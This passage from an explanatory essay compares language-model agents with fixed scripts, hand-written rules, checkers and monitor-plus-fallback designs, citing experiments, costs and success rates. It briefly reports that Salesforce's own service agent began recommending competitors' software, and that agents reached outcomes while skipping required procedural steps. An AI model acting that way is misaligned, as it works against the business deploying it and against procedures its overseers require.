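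The developers listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and found that more than half of the values already existed in the log. Software can copy the time of an event, its severity and the operator's description, because each has one right value. Other fields, such as the type of event or whether a problem was still active at the end of the shift, need judgement.

The new system works in four passes:

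1. Software copies the known values and puts the events in order.
2. The model answers specific questions about each log entry, identified by its number.
3. Software combines the two. If the model also returned a value for a copied field, the software ignores it and records the discrepancy.
4. The model links each conclusion in the finished summary to the log entries that support it.

On 15 synthetic logs, the share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had recorded no unusual conditions, so the sections stayed empty. The developers changed the software to report what it had checked and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 73% and then to 100%. It stayed at 100% when they switched to a different model.

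No model error can change the copied fields, so they have a guaranteed minimum reliability. The 100% figure means much less for the other fields, because it measures completeness, not accuracy. If the model overlooks a pending repair, the summary can now state that the review identified no follow-up tasks and still count as complete. That could be worse for the next crew than a blank section, which might prompt someone to ask.

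### Rules drafted by a model

All these systems need rules, and XCON's history shows how much work rules can take. A model can draft a rule in seconds, but people still have to check it. Handschuh and colleagues built a procedure for checking rules and tried it on a one-sentence policy that requires a receipt for any claim above 500 francs.

1. The model receives the sentence and the terms it may use, and drafts a rule.
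2. Software checks that the rule is well formed and draws only the permitted kind of conclusion.
3. The software runs the rule on test cases that the model has not seen, in a copy of the system.
4. If the draft fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. The procedure stops after three attempts, or when the same message comes back twice.
5. A person decides whether to adopt a draft that passes.

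All five trial runs produced a rule that passed the six hidden cases, three at the first attempt and two after one correction. The wording of the error message made a large difference to how often the model could repair a rule. When the message gave only the character the software had expected, the model repaired the rule at the first request in 5 of 10 runs. When the message also included instructions for fixing the mistake, the model did so in all 10. In a larger test with 12 policies, better messages raised successful repairs from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

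A faulty rule can easily pass six test cases. If a rule gives the wrong result for a share *e* of real cases, the chance that it passes *n* randomly chosen tests is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time passes six such tests 53% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching a rule that is wrong 1% of the time, the operator needs 299 tests.

A few well-chosen tests can catch more errors than many random ones. A draft rule that requires a receipt for claims of "500 or more" francs, instead of "above 500", is wrong only for claims of exactly 500. Hundreds of random claims might not include that amount, but one test at 500 would catch the error. The person writing the tests has to think of that case, though, which takes much the same knowledge as writing the rule.

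Other kinds of checking catch some faults better than others. In another St. Gallen study, ordinary software found every planted structural fault, such as a rule that could never apply. Models reviewing 64 rules detected that one was missing in only 3 of 10 cases, and in none when the rules were written as program code or a prompt. Models did better at comparing a proposed change with the reason given for it. They found a planted contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews and raised a false alarm in only 1 of 30, but the changes were short and the contradictions obvious.

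A model can also damage a rule that was fine. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) describes how models asked to improve safety rules can turn a simple threshold into a narrow range, so that "greater than 0" becomes "between 0 and 8". The new rule is well formed, but it no longer applies to a value of 9.

The LegalBench test provides the best evidence that rules drafted by a model can work on real questions. Simpson and colleagues had a model write the rules for all nine tasks from the official descriptions, typically with four to eight test cases per task and sometimes with expert guidance. The hybrid then got 900 of 949 cases right. Its perfect score on the other benchmark is not evidence about such rules, because no model wrote the rules used there.

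### More coverage, or errors in a new place

Rivelli proposes that models should write deterministic programs instead of acting themselves. Taken strictly, this removes the model from daily operation, so a change in the model can't affect the program until someone asks for a new version. This approach would suit the copied fields in Microsoft's summaries very well. It wouldn't be enough for the service agreement or the hearsay questions. There a model can write the rules in advance, but a model must also extract the facts from each new text, so errors can enter at both steps.

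Drafting rules with a model raises coverage, but the model's errors become part of the rules. Suppose a company's rules correctly settle 800 of every 1,000 claims, and clerks handle the other 200. A model then drafts rules for 100 of those 200, and the new rules settle 95 correctly. The share of claims the rules settle correctly rises from 80% to 89.5%, but five customers get a wrong decision.

If the clerks would have decided all 100 claims correctly, the company saves the cost of having them handle those claims but pays for five mistakes. That is worthwhile if a mistake costs less than 20 times as much as having a clerk handle a claim. If the new rules are right for only 70 of the 100, the limit falls to about 3.3 times.

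The five mistakes would also recur. A faulty rule might go wrong on every claim for exactly 500 francs until somebody noticed. Simpson and colleagues call the result of a badly written rule "incorrect but deterministic". A model that judged each claim separately might instead make five different, unrelated errors each month.

How soon anyone notices an error in the rules depends on whether someone compares the decisions with something other than the rules. Simpson and colleagues make this comparison before a rule goes into service, using tests written by experts. They leave open whether a change to the model that drafts the rules could lead to a wrong rule that passes every test. An operator can reduce that risk by having clerks decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's answers, then comparing the two sets of decisions. This would also reveal cases that the rules leave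 out, which tests derived from the rules cannot do.

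## Fixed scripts around the model in business software

Rules can also fix the order of a system's steps. In a script, code sets the steps in advance and calls the model at particular points, for example to interpret a message or word a reply. In an agent, the model chooses each next step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic agent as a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result until it has an answer. Developers typically limit the loop to 10 to 25 rounds, so even an agent works within a few rules.

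### One exchange, handled both ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop, "These boots are too small, can I swap them for a 43?" A script might handle this in five steps:

1. Software asks for the order number and checks it against the customer's account.
2. A rule checks that the order is less than 30 days old.
3. The model reads the message and returns the new size, 43.
4. A rule checks that this differs from the old size, and software reserves a pair.
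5. The model writes a confirmation, and software sends it with a return label and a satisfaction survey.

An agent receives the same policy as text and can call the same stock and order software. It might check the stock first, find no size 43, and offer the customer a 44 or a refund. It might also reserve the boots before checking the date, or skip the survey.

Suppose another customer writes, "You sent me two left boots." The script's author assumed that people exchange boots only for a different size, so the script prompts for a size. The customer answers "the same", and step 4 refuses the exchange. A better model would not help, because the script has nowhere to record what is wrong with the boots. Unless it passes such cases to a person, the script caps the yield at the share of requests its author foresaw. The agent can order another pair in the same size, but it might also promise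 compensation the shop doesn't offer.

### Salesforce and the missing surveys

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has a product called Agentforce for building agents. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, said that everyone at the company had been more confident in the models a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, she blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions.

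A longer summary of the report, Wallstreetcn's *"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025), gives two examples. Agentforce's chief technology officer, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, said that models start to omit instructions when given more than eight. Vivint, a home security company with 2.5 million customers, had instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes failed to. Vivint and Salesforce added a trigger, ordinary software that sends the survey every time.

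Eight instructions is probably not a fixed limit. If a model follows each instruction 99% of the time and its lapses are independent, it follows every instruction in 92% of conversations when there are 8 and in 82% when there are 20. The reasoning model that Handschuh and colleagues tested made almost no errors on protocols of up to 48 questions.

Vivint's trigger guarantees a minimum level of reliability without limiting how well the system can perform, because the company wants a survey after every conversation. A rule at Salesforce did limit what an agent could do. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes how the company's own service agent started recommending competitors' software. Salesforce then banned it from mentioning any other company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The company replaced the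 ban with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. The agent could answer those customers again, but only the model's judgement now stops it from recommending a competitor.

Salesforce's broader answer was Agent Script, a language that lets developers mix fixed steps with steps left to the model. Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* explains that Agent Script turns words such as "always", "before" and "never" into logic that software executes. For example, when a customer requests an exchange, the software runs required actions around the model's part of the conversation. Agent Script is also meant to prevent "drift", where the agent loses track of a form because the customer filling it in asks about something else.

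Salesforce objected to the idea that it was retreating. A spokesperson quoted in *Salesforce Refines Agentforce Strategy as Enterprise AI Moves From Experimentation to Scale* (Harikrishnan, 2025) said that models are "amazing" but "can't run your business by themselves". Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that 90% consistency is not acceptable in finance or healthcare. Thattai gave the example of the recruitment firm Adecco, where a model talks to job candidates but must follow the screening procedure exactly. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) calls the added rules a step forward.

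Both accounts can be true. Salesforce kept models for conversation and interpretation, but stopped relying on written instructions alone to make them carry out steps that must always happen. It retreated from one use of models, which was probably sensible.

The executives' remarks and Vivint's surveys are specific, reported facts. Salesforce's promise that scripts get rules "right every time" is marketing, and the company's statements give no success rate for the same task before and after the change. Later figures cover sales and interest, which are poor guides to reliability. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* put Agentforce's revenue at about $1.2 billion a year, but also cited a survey in which only a third of Salesforce's partners saw strong interest in it. Salesforce researchers describe a suitable method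 for measuring reliability in *EDGE* (2026). They generate conversations for the different paths through an agent's script, run each several times and compare the agent's behaviour with the prescribed path. This can show whether the agent follows the script, but it can't detect mistakes in the script itself.

### Scripts and agents on the same tasks

Better evidence comes from experiments that give the same model the same tasks with and without a script. They disagree sharply.

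The clearest result against scripts comes from *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped simulated customers book trips, fix problems with Zoom and make insurance claims. In the scripted version, a script built with the popular tool LangGraph gave the model instructions for one step at a time. In the unscripted version, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt and kept track of its own progress. The scripted version failed in 100 of 600 conversations and the unscripted version in 34. Another model, GPT-4.1, also rated the unscripted conversations higher for task success, accuracy and consistency.

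Including the whole procedure in every call made the unscripted conversations 1.3 to 1.4 times as expensive, at 8 to 22 cents each. That works out to 21 to 41 cents per failure avoided, which is very little for an insurance claim.

*STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a scripted system that the bank BMO, where the researchers work, is trying out internally. A model drafts a chart of steps from a written policy, people review it, and software then moves each case from step to step. At each step the model sees only the part of the policy it needs. The researchers compared this system with an agent that had the full policy, in 18 pairings of a task with a model. The share of cases handled correctly in all three runs was higher with the script in every pairing, by 7.5 to 66 percentage points.

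The two scripts differed in what chose the next step. In the LangGraph version, the model chose a branch at every fork without seeing the whole procedure, and Dennis and colleagues trace many failures to wrong choices there. Misclassifying an insurance claim at the start, for example, led to the wrong questions and then the wrong decision on coverage. In the BMO system, code chose the branch based on the result of the previous step.

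A further test at BMO suggests that this matters a lot. When the researchers let GPT-5.6 Luna choose the next step, its three-run score on telecoms support fell from 92.5% to 45.0%, not far above the 32.5% it scored as an agent. On bank disputes, the score fell only from 96% to 84%. The test explains the disagreement only in part, because the model could jump to any step in the chart, which is harder than choosing a branch at a fork. Still, a script that leaves the branching to a model with a narrow view may have the disadvantages of both designs.

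Another difference is that the agents in the first experiment only talked and had no tools. Dennis and colleagues accept that scripts may still help when an agent has to use outside systems or when the model is weaker. One of their examples is also less convincing than it looks. They blame the script for losing track of whether a €2,600 travel budget was per person, but in the published excerpt the customer first mentions this when correcting the agent.

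Scripts seem to help most when tools fail. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and three other older models on customer service tasks that required calls to software. When everything worked and the customer supplied all the details, GPT-4o scored 0.87 out of 1 with or without a script. When a tool failed, it scored 0.86 with a script and 0.51 without. When details were missing, it scored 0.53 with a script and 0.31 without. The unscripted agent often carried on despite the problem, while the scripted one stopped. Any missing, extra or misplaced call meant a score of zero, so the test rewarded following the procedure exactly. The researchers' company, Observe.AI, uses the scripted design for more than 6,000 calls a day.

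Scripts also help more when the order of steps matters. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a design between a script and an agent. GPT 5.4 acted as the agent, while a second copy of the model tracked the conversation on a flowchart and advised the agent what to do next. Software stored the position on the chart and blocked the agent's first unauthorised change after each customer message. On telecoms support, where about 54% of the policy's requirements concerned the order of steps, the share of tasks completed in all four runs rose from 19% to 61%. On retail, where under 4% of the requirements did, it rose only from 60% to 61%.

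The table shows the share of single runs that succeeded. For Kang and colleagues, the last column is the agent with its adviser.

| Study and task | Model | Agent | Script or guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues, travel | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Dennis and colleagues, insurance | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.0% | 83.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, retail | GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8% | 73.3% |
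| Luo and colleagues, telecoms | GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.8% | 95.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, bank disputes | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.7% | 95.3% |
| Kang and colleagues, retail | GPT 5.4 | 80.0% | 80.9% |
| Kang and colleagues, telecoms | GPT 5.4 | 38.4% | 86.6% |

The telecoms gains may depend on how the researchers set up the unscripted agent. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects published scores, lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9% on the same benchmark, compared with the 38.4% that Kang and colleagues measured. Different settings or simulated customers could account for the gap. If the right settings bring an unscripted model to 99%, a script can add almost nothing to its score on that task.

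The BMO script cost less than the agent in two of the 18 pairings and up to 14 times as much in the others. Each additional correct case cost about 2.5 cents in model fees for GPT-5.6 Luna on telecoms, and about $2.25 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a review of suspected referral abuse, where the agent was already right 91% of the time. Luo and colleagues did not measure the work of writing and updating the charts, which could easily cost a small operation more than the fees.

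Their results also show that an agent can reach the right outcome while skipping required steps. On long bank disputes, the agents got the outcome right without attempting anything forbidden in 72% to 77% of runs, but never completed every required step. Omitting a step does no harm if it was only a means to the right outcome, but if the law requires that step, every one of those runs is a failure.

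Stronger models may have less trouble following procedures. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, Claude Opus 5 met every requirement in 64% of runs and broke a procedural or protective rule in 4%. Most of its failures came from not reaching the goal, so a script that only enforced those rules would fix few of them.

### The bitter lesson

The argument that scripts become less useful over time goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power, such as search and learning, eventually beat systems built on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. His examples included chess and Go.

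*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) applies the argument to the prompts, tools and fixed steps around a model, which developers call a harness or scaffolding. In its tests on machine-learning engineering, a specialised harness gave a weaker model an advantage, but a stronger model with a basic harness tended to close the gap. The paper concludes that a specialised harness gives no lasting advantage.

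There are at least two possible reasons. One is model size. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out each step of a harness may be too small to do the whole computation by itself. Larger models trained to reproduce what a smaller model did with a harness eventually matched and then exceeded it. The other reason is that laboratories now train models extensively on agent work, so a model may already have learned the habits that a harness once supplied.

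Figures for coding agents seem to support Sutton. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on its harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. This comparison is rough because the second range covers fewer harnesses and mixes two models. In a cleaner comparison, Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8% with a harness of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

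### What happened when developers removed scaffolding

Removing a script improved results in the experiment by Dennis and colleagues. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports something similar for tools. It compared agents that had a prepared list of tools, agents that used the website, and agents that had only a command line, where they could write their own commands. On GitLab, a platform for software projects, the agents with prepared tools completed 45% to 49% of tasks, well below the others. On the business platform ServiceNow, command-line agents scored highest with all four models tested, although for two models their lead over the website agents was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a command line completed 77.5% of tasks across all the platforms, at 9 cents a task.

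*ReCreate* (2026) argues that scaffolding designed by people limits performance. Five coding agents, all using GPT-4o, tried to fix the same 300 software problems. The best agent fixed 147, while the five between them fixed 184 different problems. The paper attributes the 37 extra fixes to limits in the best agent's scaffolding. This probably overstates the effect of scaffolding, because five attempts with the same scaffolding would also fix more problems than one.

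In other cases, less scaffolding made things worse or hardly mattered:

- In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), an agent built for the task succeeded 79% of the time on average, compared with 37% for a minimal general one. The general agent ranged from 9% to 63% depending on the model, so a better model made up for part of the missing structure.
- *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that a small added procedure still helped the recent model GPT-5.6-sol on two game-like tests, but made little difference on command-line tasks.
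- *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave an agent the same 12 tasks with brief or detailed instructions. The detailed ones led it to pass more checkpoints at about the same cost.
- In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), mechanically shortening an agent's instructions barely changed its success rate. Having a model rewrite them lowered it by 13 points, which could be chance. Moving from a small model to a large one raised it by up to 27.

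Developers can also loosen a script without removing it. In *ControlScope* (2026), a model could revise a fixed program of steps while the program was running. The program completed 13 of 20 tasks without revisions, 15 or 16 when the revising model reasoned before answering, and between 10 and 13 when a fast model revised it. The differences are uncertain with so few tasks, but they suggest that only a sufficiently capable model can safely change its own script.

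The evidence suggests that improvements in models often matter more than the scaffolding and make some of it unnecessary, but it doesn't support removing all of it. Which parts become unnecessary depends on the task and the model.

### How a useful rule becomes a burden

Suppose a shop's model misreads the order number in 6% of exchanges. The developers add a step that repeats the number and asks the customer to confirm it. This catches every misreading, but 2% of customers give up at the extra question, so the success rate rises by about 4 percentage points. A year later the shop switches to a model that misreads only 1% of order numbers. Because 2% of customers still give up at the question, the step now lowers the success rate by a percentage point.

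As with the refund checker, when the model improves, it makes fewer of the errors this step is meant to prevent. The step then goes out of date even if the business stays the same, unlike rules in expert systems such as XCON, which went out of date when the products changed.

A rule that the model no longer needs is also hard to spot. While the confirmation step is running, the shop's records contain almost no wrong order numbers, so the step appears to be preventing errors even though the new model would rarely make them without it.

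The argument applies to rules that compensate for a model's weakness. The shop's 30-day limit on exchanges is a decision about what the shop offers, and a better model won't make it obsolete. Sutton's essay is about how to solve problems, so it gives no reason to remove limits like this one. A better model may need less help following the limit, but a company may still want a guarantee that the model follows it.

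Salesforce expects to make its scripts more flexible as it collects data on how agents perform. It compares today's agents to a college intern who starts with a script and gets more freedom after proving reliable. An early sign of this change is Hunter, a sales agent that makes its own plan and works on it for weeks, described in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026). In the same release, however, Salesforce advertised its back-office agent for following fixed steps and recording every action. Salesforce also did not explain in its announcement of Hunter how a company sets the point at which the agent must ask for approval.

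### Testing whether a rule is still worth keeping

A team can test a rule by running the same model on the same cases with and without it. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) provides a good template. It compared three versions of a business agent: one with the rules enforced in code, one with the rules only in the prompt, and one with a separate filter on the output. The version with enforcement in code let no violations through, while the one with the filter let through 30. Including a prompt-only version is important because teams that don't enforce a rule in code will usually put it in the prompt instead.

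For the shop's confirmation step, the test could go as follows:

1. Write down which mistake the step should prevent.
2. Collect past exchanges, including some with hard-to-read order numbers and some that the script handled badly.
3. Run each exchange several times with the step, without it, and with an instruction in its place.
4. Count the wrong orders, the correct exchanges lost and the cost of each version.
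5. Repeat the test whenever the model changes.

Simulated customers may be more patient than real ones, so the shop would need a small live trial to measure how many give up.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports tests in which researchers removed parts of the larger model's harness one at a time and ran each version four times. They treated differences below 3.5 percentage points as noise. Removing one part also disabled two others that depended on it, so a team should check what else depends on a rule before attributing a change to it.

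Some rules are not worth testing. To be 95% sure that a model omits Vivint's survey in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, the company would need about 3,000 conversations in a row in which the model included it. Keeping the trigger is simpler, because it costs almost nothing and doesn't block anything useful.

Where a mistake would be serious, a team can keep running the script and record what the model would have done, or have staff approve the model's suggestions before they take effect. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a live system in which staff accepted 92% of the model's suggestions to transfer a chat, but 85% of its suggestions to close one. On those figures, it would be better to loosen the script for transfers first, particularly since a wrongly transferred customer still reaches someone.

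## Fast and slow systems, and fallbacks that take over

A script sends every request of one kind through the same steps, while other systems choose case by case between two components that can do the same job. One component is usually quicker or more capable, and the other slower or more dependable. The reliability of such a system depends heavily on the part that chooses between them. Some developers take their terms for this design from psychology, and others from aircraft control.

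### Opposite uses of the same labels

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two-system account of thinking that Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made popular. System 1 is quick, intuitive and often unconscious. System 2 is slow, logical and deliberate. Some tasks, such as reading, move from System 2 to System 1 with practice, but complex arithmetic always takes effort. People also have metacognition, the ability to reflect on their own thinking, which helps them notice when a quick answer isn't good enough.

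Dividing thinking into two separate systems, fast and slow, is probably a simplification. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) says the consensus has moved towards a spectrum between them. It also describes a study in which language models predicted whether people would find short financial phrases positive, neutral or negative. The models did better when prompted to answer intuitively than when prompted to deliberate, because the people had judged the phrases quickly too.

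In 2023 Google announced that its chatbot Bard could run code to help with calculations. In the announcement, quoted in Decision Management Community's *Combining LLM with Traditional Coding*, Google called the language model System 1 and traditional code System 2. A model that has to answer a long division problem at once may get it wrong, whereas code works through the steps.

*AI agents*, from the business software company SAP, reverses the labels. When someone asks SAP's assistant, Joule, to create a purchase order, Joule matches the request to a "skill", a routine that runs the same way every time. SAP calls this System 1. Agents that reason with a language model are System 2, and SAP reserves them for work such as evaluating analytical data. Between the two, Joule can run several skills in sequence, for example to create an order and then confirm it to the supplier.

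Both mappings make sense, because Google compared two ways of reaching an answer and SAP compared how much thinking a request takes. A language model is intuitive compared with a program that does long division, but slow and deliberate compared with a stored routine.

A third group of developers uses the labels for two learned components. This group includes the self-driving car company Waymo and builders of robots in which a slow vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) directs a fast controller.

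So the labels "fast" and "slow" don't show where the hand-written rules are, and only the rules matter to whether the system's abilities are capped. Joule's rules are in its fast part, where a fixed skill limits what can be done with the requests Joule sends to it, but not with those that go to an agent. Bard's rules are those of a general programming language, so they limit very little. Even if both parts are learned, hand-written rules elsewhere can limit the system, such as rules in the component that chooses between the parts or in a check on the output. A robot whose slow model can only pick from a list of hand-built movements is limited in the same way as a voice assistant with a fixed list of commands.

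### A controller that decides when to think harder

SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI", is a design from IBM and several universities. A fast solver always answers first, and a metacognitive controller then either accepts that answer or calls a slow solver.

In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues tested the design on a navigation task. The system had to cross a grid to a goal without being given the goal's position. It lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint, and earned 10 for reaching the goal. The fast solver chose the move that had worked best in the past. The slow solver used a model of human decision-making to weigh how good each move would be with and without the constraints.

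For each move, the controller works roughly as follows:

1. It sets its trust in the fast solver to the solver's stated confidence or the share of its past moves that broke no constraint, whichever is lower.
2. It accepts the fast move if the route is scoring about as well as usual and trust is above a set level, called risk aversion.
3. Otherwise it estimates how long the slow solver would take, and accepts the fast move if too little time is left.
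4. If there is time, it calls the slow solver when the expected gain in points outweighs the cost in time.

People wrote these rules, but some of the values in them change with experience. After every batch of routes, the controller replays some of the routes with the slow solver alone. If that would have scored better, the controller calls the slow solver more readily from then on.

The researchers made the fast solver worse by having it choose some moves at random. The table shows the average score per route, where less negative is better, and the average time the combined system took. The slow solver alone took 236 milliseconds.

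| Fast solver's random moves | Fast alone | Slow alone | Combined | Time, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −622 | −208 | −156 | 100 ms |
| A quarter | −453 | −208 | −122 | 70 ms |
| All | −3,245 | −208 | −213 | 207 ms |

With a reasonable fast solver, the combination scored better than either solver alone and took less than half as long as the slow one. It did almost as well as the slow solver even when the fast solver was useless, as it should if the slow solver provides a floor on reliability.

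That floor depended on the controller's settings. In a separate run with slightly different grids, the slow solver alone scored −40 and a fully random fast solver scored −2,452. With its usual setting, the controller used the slow solver for 37% of moves, and the combination scored −430. A setting that favored the fast solver more cut the slow solver's share to 7% of moves, and the score fell to −2,347.

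Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also varied the system's risk aversion. Raising it from its lowest to its highest value cut the average number of broken constraints per route from 1.75 to 0.94 and increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34%.

The slow solver in these tests relied partly on learned values, so the tests don't directly compare a model with rules. A second experiment, by Fabiano and colleagues, comes closer to that comparison. The fast part was Plansformer, a small language model trained to write plans, and the slow part was one of two conventional planning programs, FD or LPG. The controller simulated the model's plan and called the planner if the plan failed and enough time remained. The test had 600 problems from six families, including the block-stacking puzzles in Blocks World, with a limit of 60 seconds per problem.

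| System | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.8% | 68.0% | 2.2 s |
| FD alone | 76.2% | 76.2% | 17.1 s |
| Model, then FD | 84.3% | 81.0% | 8.7 s |
| LPG alone | 100% | 45.5% | 0.7 s |
| Model, then LPG | 100% | 76.2% | 2.4 s |

This is one of the few experiments that show what each part contributes, because each part was also run alone. With FD, the combination solved more problems than either part, and most of the gain came from Blocks World. The model solved 68% of those problems and FD solved 51%. Together they solved 83%, about what we would expect if they failed independently. On another family of problems, where FD usually ran out of time, the model solved 23% and adding FD did not increase that.

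LPG, by contrast, solved every problem by itself in under a second. Adding the language model made the system nearly four times slower and no more reliable, though the combined system found the shortest plan more often. A developer who had tried only FD would have concluded that the job needed a language model, when switching to LPG would have improved reliability more.

The controller also slows the system down on easy problems. FD alone solved the ferry problems in 0.08 seconds on average, but the combination took 2 seconds because the model always went first. The Behavioural Insights Team warns of this kind of waste and cites a critic who compared such a component to a middle manager. The team's examples of the approach include OpenAI's GPT-5, which launched with a "router" that sent each query to a faster or slower model.

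### Two learned solvers and a hand-written test

In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025), Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues replaced the conventional slow solver with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Hand-written rules remained only in the controller, which checked program repairs by running the corrected program on a set of tests, and graph colourings by counting the connected pairs of points that shared a colour. If an answer failed, the controller sent the fast model feedback on the errors and let it try again up to 15 times before calling the reasoning model.

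All the models had 8 billion parameters, which is small. The combination repaired 70% of faulty Python programs and 73% of faulty C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model alone. On graphs with 25 points, the combination solved 42% of the problems, while the reasoning model alone solved 2%.

The reasoning model on its own got one attempt and no feedback, so this isn't good evidence for having two systems. The fast model alone, with feedback and retries, already beat the reasoning model. Most of the gain seems to come from that feedback loop, the same one that checkers use. The rules don't limit the system here, because the test accepts any valid colouring or working program.

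When the fast model handed over program repair problems, the reasoning model did better if it saw the failed attempts. On graph colouring, it did better when it saw only the original problem. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt helps if the fix is local, as with one bug in a program, but hinders if the whole answer may have to change.

### Simplex

Engineers who work on aircraft and other physical systems use a similar structure for a different purpose, which is to use a component they can't prove safe. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, sets out the design now known as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), a student of Sha's, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

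Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is slow but proven to work, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify.

1. The fast program may rearrange the items in the list, but it can't add, delete or change any of them.
2. A timer gives it only as long as it is supposed to need.
3. If it finishes in time, a short verified program goes through the list once and confirms that the items are in order.
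4. If it runs late or the order is wrong, the slow program sorts the list.

The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is. A person could even do the fast sorting. The slow program also sets a minimum speed, which a faster verified program would raise.

A steering command for an aircraft is rarely so easy to check, because nobody can tell in the moment whether it is correct. But software can calculate whether the aircraft would still be stable after carrying it out. If so, the command goes ahead, and if not, the backup takes control. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws that were developed for the older Boeing 747 and that engineers had understood for decades.

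*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, a 2022 paper on autonomous vehicles, compares the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, in which the pilot flies and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it and pulls it up in a set manoeuvre.

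### What the monitor and the fallback each contribute

Suppose a shop adds a monitor to its refund system, and the monitor can hand a request over to a simpler fallback. Let *e* be the share of requests that the model gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the monitor detects, *f* the share of right results on which it raises a false alarm, and *s* the share of handed-over requests that the fallback gets right. Then

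success = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + [(1 − *e*)*f* + *ed*]*s*

The part before the plus sign covers requests that the model gets right and the monitor does not flag. The square brackets cover all requests that go to the fallback, after either a false alarm or a detected error.

If *e* = 5%, *d* = 90%, *f* = 4% and *s* = 80%, the model gets 950 out of 1,000 requests right. The monitor lets 912 of those through and wrongly sends 38 to the fallback. It also detects 45 of the 50 errors, so the fallback receives 83 requests and gets about 66 right. The whole system therefore gets about 978 requests right, or 97.8%, compared with 95% for the model alone.

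The same formula can be written as

success = (1 − *e*) × [1 − *f*(1 − *s*)] + *e* × *ds*

With a perfect model, success is 1 − *f*(1 − *s*), or 99.2%. This is the upper limit, however much the model improves, because the monitor would still hand over some good results and the fallback would spoil some of them. With a model that is always wrong, success is *d* × *s*, or 72%, which is the lower limit.

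| Case | *e* | *d* | *f* | *s* | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 90% | 4% | 80% | 97.8% |
| Monitor detects no errors | 5% | 0% | 4% | 80% | 94.2% |
| Model always wrong | 100% | 90% | 4% | 80% | 72.0% |
| Perfect model | 0% | 90% | 4% | 80% | 99.2% |
| Better model | 1% | 90% | 4% | 80% | 98.9% |
| Stricter monitor | 5% | 99% | 20% | 80% | 95.2% |

The floor depends on the monitor as much as on the fallback, since halving either *d* or *s* halves it. A fallback that is never used adds nothing, as shown by the SOFAI controller that seldom switched to its fallback. If the monitor detects no errors but still raises false alarms, the system does worse than the model alone. In the last row, a stricter monitor catches almost every error but also hands over a fifth of the good results, which cancels nearly all of the benefit.

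Sha's sorting program is the ideal case. The check never misses a badly sorted list, the slow program always works, and a false alarm only wastes time. So *d* and *s* are both 100%, and every list is sorted correctly whatever *e* is.

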